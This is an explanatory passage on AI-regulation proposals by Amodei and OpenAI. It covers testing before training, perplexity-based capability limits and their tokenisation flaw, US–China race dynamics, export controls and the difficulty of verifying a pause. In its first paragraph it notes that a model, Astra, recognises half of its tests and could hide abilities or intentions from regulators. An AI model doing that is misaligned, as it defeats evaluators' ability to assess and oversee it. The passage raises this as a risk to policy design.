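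In his second essay, Amodei therefore asks Congress for a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally. Companies would have to let evaluators inside, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the law would limit both self-improvement and the general pace of development. A regulator could limit the pace either by capping the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or by forbidding any model above a certain level of ability until its safeguards were good enough. Amodei prefers the second method, but it depends on accurate tests, and a model that recognises half of its tests, as Astra does, could hide abilities or intentions from the regulator.

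OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has a similar measurement problem. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI can surpass people, which the industry would raise as its safeguards improve. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one guide to a model's ability. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each successive piece of a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

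OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. The first model reads the passage as 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 2⁴⁰⁰ᐟ¹⁰⁰, or 16. The second splits it into 200 shorter pieces and has a perplexity of 2⁴⁰⁰ᐟ²⁰⁰, or 4. The models predict the passage equally well, but under a limit based on perplexity, the second would count as far more capable. The industry could fix this by measuring how well models predict each character instead, if everyone also used the same text.

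UA.News also notes that Amodei wants agencies to have the power to block a release, while OpenAI does not explain what would happen to a company that broke OpenAI's proposed limits. Without a penalty, the OpenAI plan could reassure companies that are willing to slow down, but it could not stop one that wanted to race.

### Developers outside the agreement

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies lead them by six to twelve months, so they could not catch up during his six-week delay, which is between 12% and 23% of that lead. But in September he wrote that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that long would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

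Amodei wants to widen the United States' lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, preventing theft and stopping unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. It compares his plan to the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. It argues that in their model the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting off its chips does not make it more afraid.

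The objection is correct that the laggard keeps racing, but a wider capability gap still makes the leader's pause much safer. In the earlier Subversion example, a laggard that races against a paused leader wins 38% of the time. If the gap doubles to 0.4, it wins only about 8% of the time. Export controls could therefore support a longer pause if they worked, although they might also convince China that the pause was meant to keep it behind. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

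A joint pause would be hard to verify. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It points to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

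The American government has shown little interest in slowing down. Trump responded to the first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Both men were stating premise 1, and both are in a position to impose or refuse a common limit. Leaders who believe the premise are likely to act on it, whether or not it is true. The American and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could reduce false alarms without slowing either side.

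Zvi considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and the figures support him for a delay of weeks. The lead offers less protection against the misuse of models that are already available. If open models are a few months behind, anyone can soon download one with abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve for vetted users. A limit on a model's hacking abilities then mainly gives software companies time to find and fix weaknesses with the restricted model before attackers have an equivalent.
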